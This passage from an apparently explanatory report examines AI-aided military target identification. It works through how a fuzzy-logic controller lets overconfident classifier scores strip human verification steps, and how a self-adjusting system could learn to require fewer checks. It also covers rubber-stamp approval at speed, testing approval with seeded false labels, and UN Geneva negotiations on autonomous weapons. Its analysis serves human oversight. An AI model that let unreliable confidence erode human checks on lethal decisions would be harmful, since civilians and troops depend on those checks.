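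The controller combines the confidence score with the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial. A human always makes the final decision to attack. With maximum human involvement, a person also verifies every earlier step, from detecting the target to choosing the weapon and checking for danger to friendly troops and civilians. With minimum involvement, AI does all of these steps and an officer makes only the final decision.

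The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. In one of the paper's examples, a score of 0.80 counts as 85% "high" and 15% "moderate". Each combination of confidence and risk tolerance has a value for human involvement of 0 (minimum), 0.5 (moderate) or 1 (maximum). The controller averages the values that apply, weighting each by how strongly it applies. A result below 0.25 means minimum involvement, and one above 0.75 means maximum.

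Suppose the commander's risk tolerance is fully "high", and moderate confidence then calls for moderate involvement. A score of 0.80 gives

0.85 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075,

so the target gets the minimum of checks. Now suppose the software is overconfident, and such labels are right only 66% of the time. In the paper's example, a score of 0.66 is half "high" and half "moderate", which gives 0.25, just enough for moderate involvement. Overconfidence of 14 percentage points has removed a safeguard. Even moderate involvement would not fully restore it, because a person then inspects the label only if the same unreliable score falls below a threshold.

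The more a score overstates accuracy, the more damage it does. If 100 labels scored 0.9 but only 25 were right, as in the case Major General Simpson described, 75 would be wrong. An analyst who inspected them all and caught 80% of the mistakes would let 15 wrong targets through to the officer who makes the final decision. If the controller skipped the analyst because of the high scores, all 75 would reach the officer.

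Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers make mistakes on unfamiliar images, such as half-hidden vehicles in winter when the training images showed exposed ones in summer. They recommend that analysts spot-check images in which the software found nothing. Spot-checking high-scoring labels would also help. If analysts inspected a random 5% of them, they would soon discover an error rate of 75%. The paper presents a design and no test results, so it doesn't show how often the controller would remove the wrong check.

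The paper also suggests that AI could later learn how many checks to require from how often people had corrected its earlier choices. This would work only if people kept reviewing those choices carefully. If tired officers stopped making corrections, the system would learn to require fewer checks.

The commander's dial also raises a legal problem, because a commander can accept more danger for his own troops but can't save time by waiving the duty to verify targets. The dial would need a lower limit that rises whenever further checks are feasible.

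### Approval at speed

The proposal depends on the final human decision being a real check. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 doubted that human approval was enough to keep people in control. The Minab school strike had made the issue more urgent, although no published finding attributes that strike to image recognition. The critics argue that a person who must approve targets faster than he can examine them is only passing on the machine's choice.

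Defenders reply that software can make identification more accurate. Pentagon officials quoted by NDTV said that AI gives commanders better information and leaves the decisions to them. Lowrance and colleagues point out that software is not affected by fatigue or stress, which can impair analysts' judgement.

Whether human review is adequate depends not only on how fast targets are identified but also on how many people review them, how long they have, and whether they can see evidence other than the label. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One person approving them all would have had 86 seconds for each, but ten people working around the clock would have had over 14 minutes.

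The defenders' claim about accuracy may be true of some systems, but human analysts did better than Maven in the published comparison. More accurate software would not prove that an officer's approval was a real check, since an officer who approved every label would be exactly as accurate as the software. An army could test this by secretly adding labels it knows to be wrong to the queue during an exercise. Approval is a real check if officers reject most of these labels, but if they approve nearly all of them, it is a formality even if the rules describe it as a check.

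### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to draw up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding treaty immediately.

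Aided systems probably fall outside this mandate because a person selects each target, but the boundary isn't fixed, since states have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. An earlier draft came closer to covering aided systems. According to Glavcom, it required a person to verify military targets identified by AI before a strike, until the American and Russian delegations had the clause removed on the last day of the September talks. Unless the experts restore it, a gunner's duty to verify the software's labels rests on the existing law of armed conflict and on national rules.
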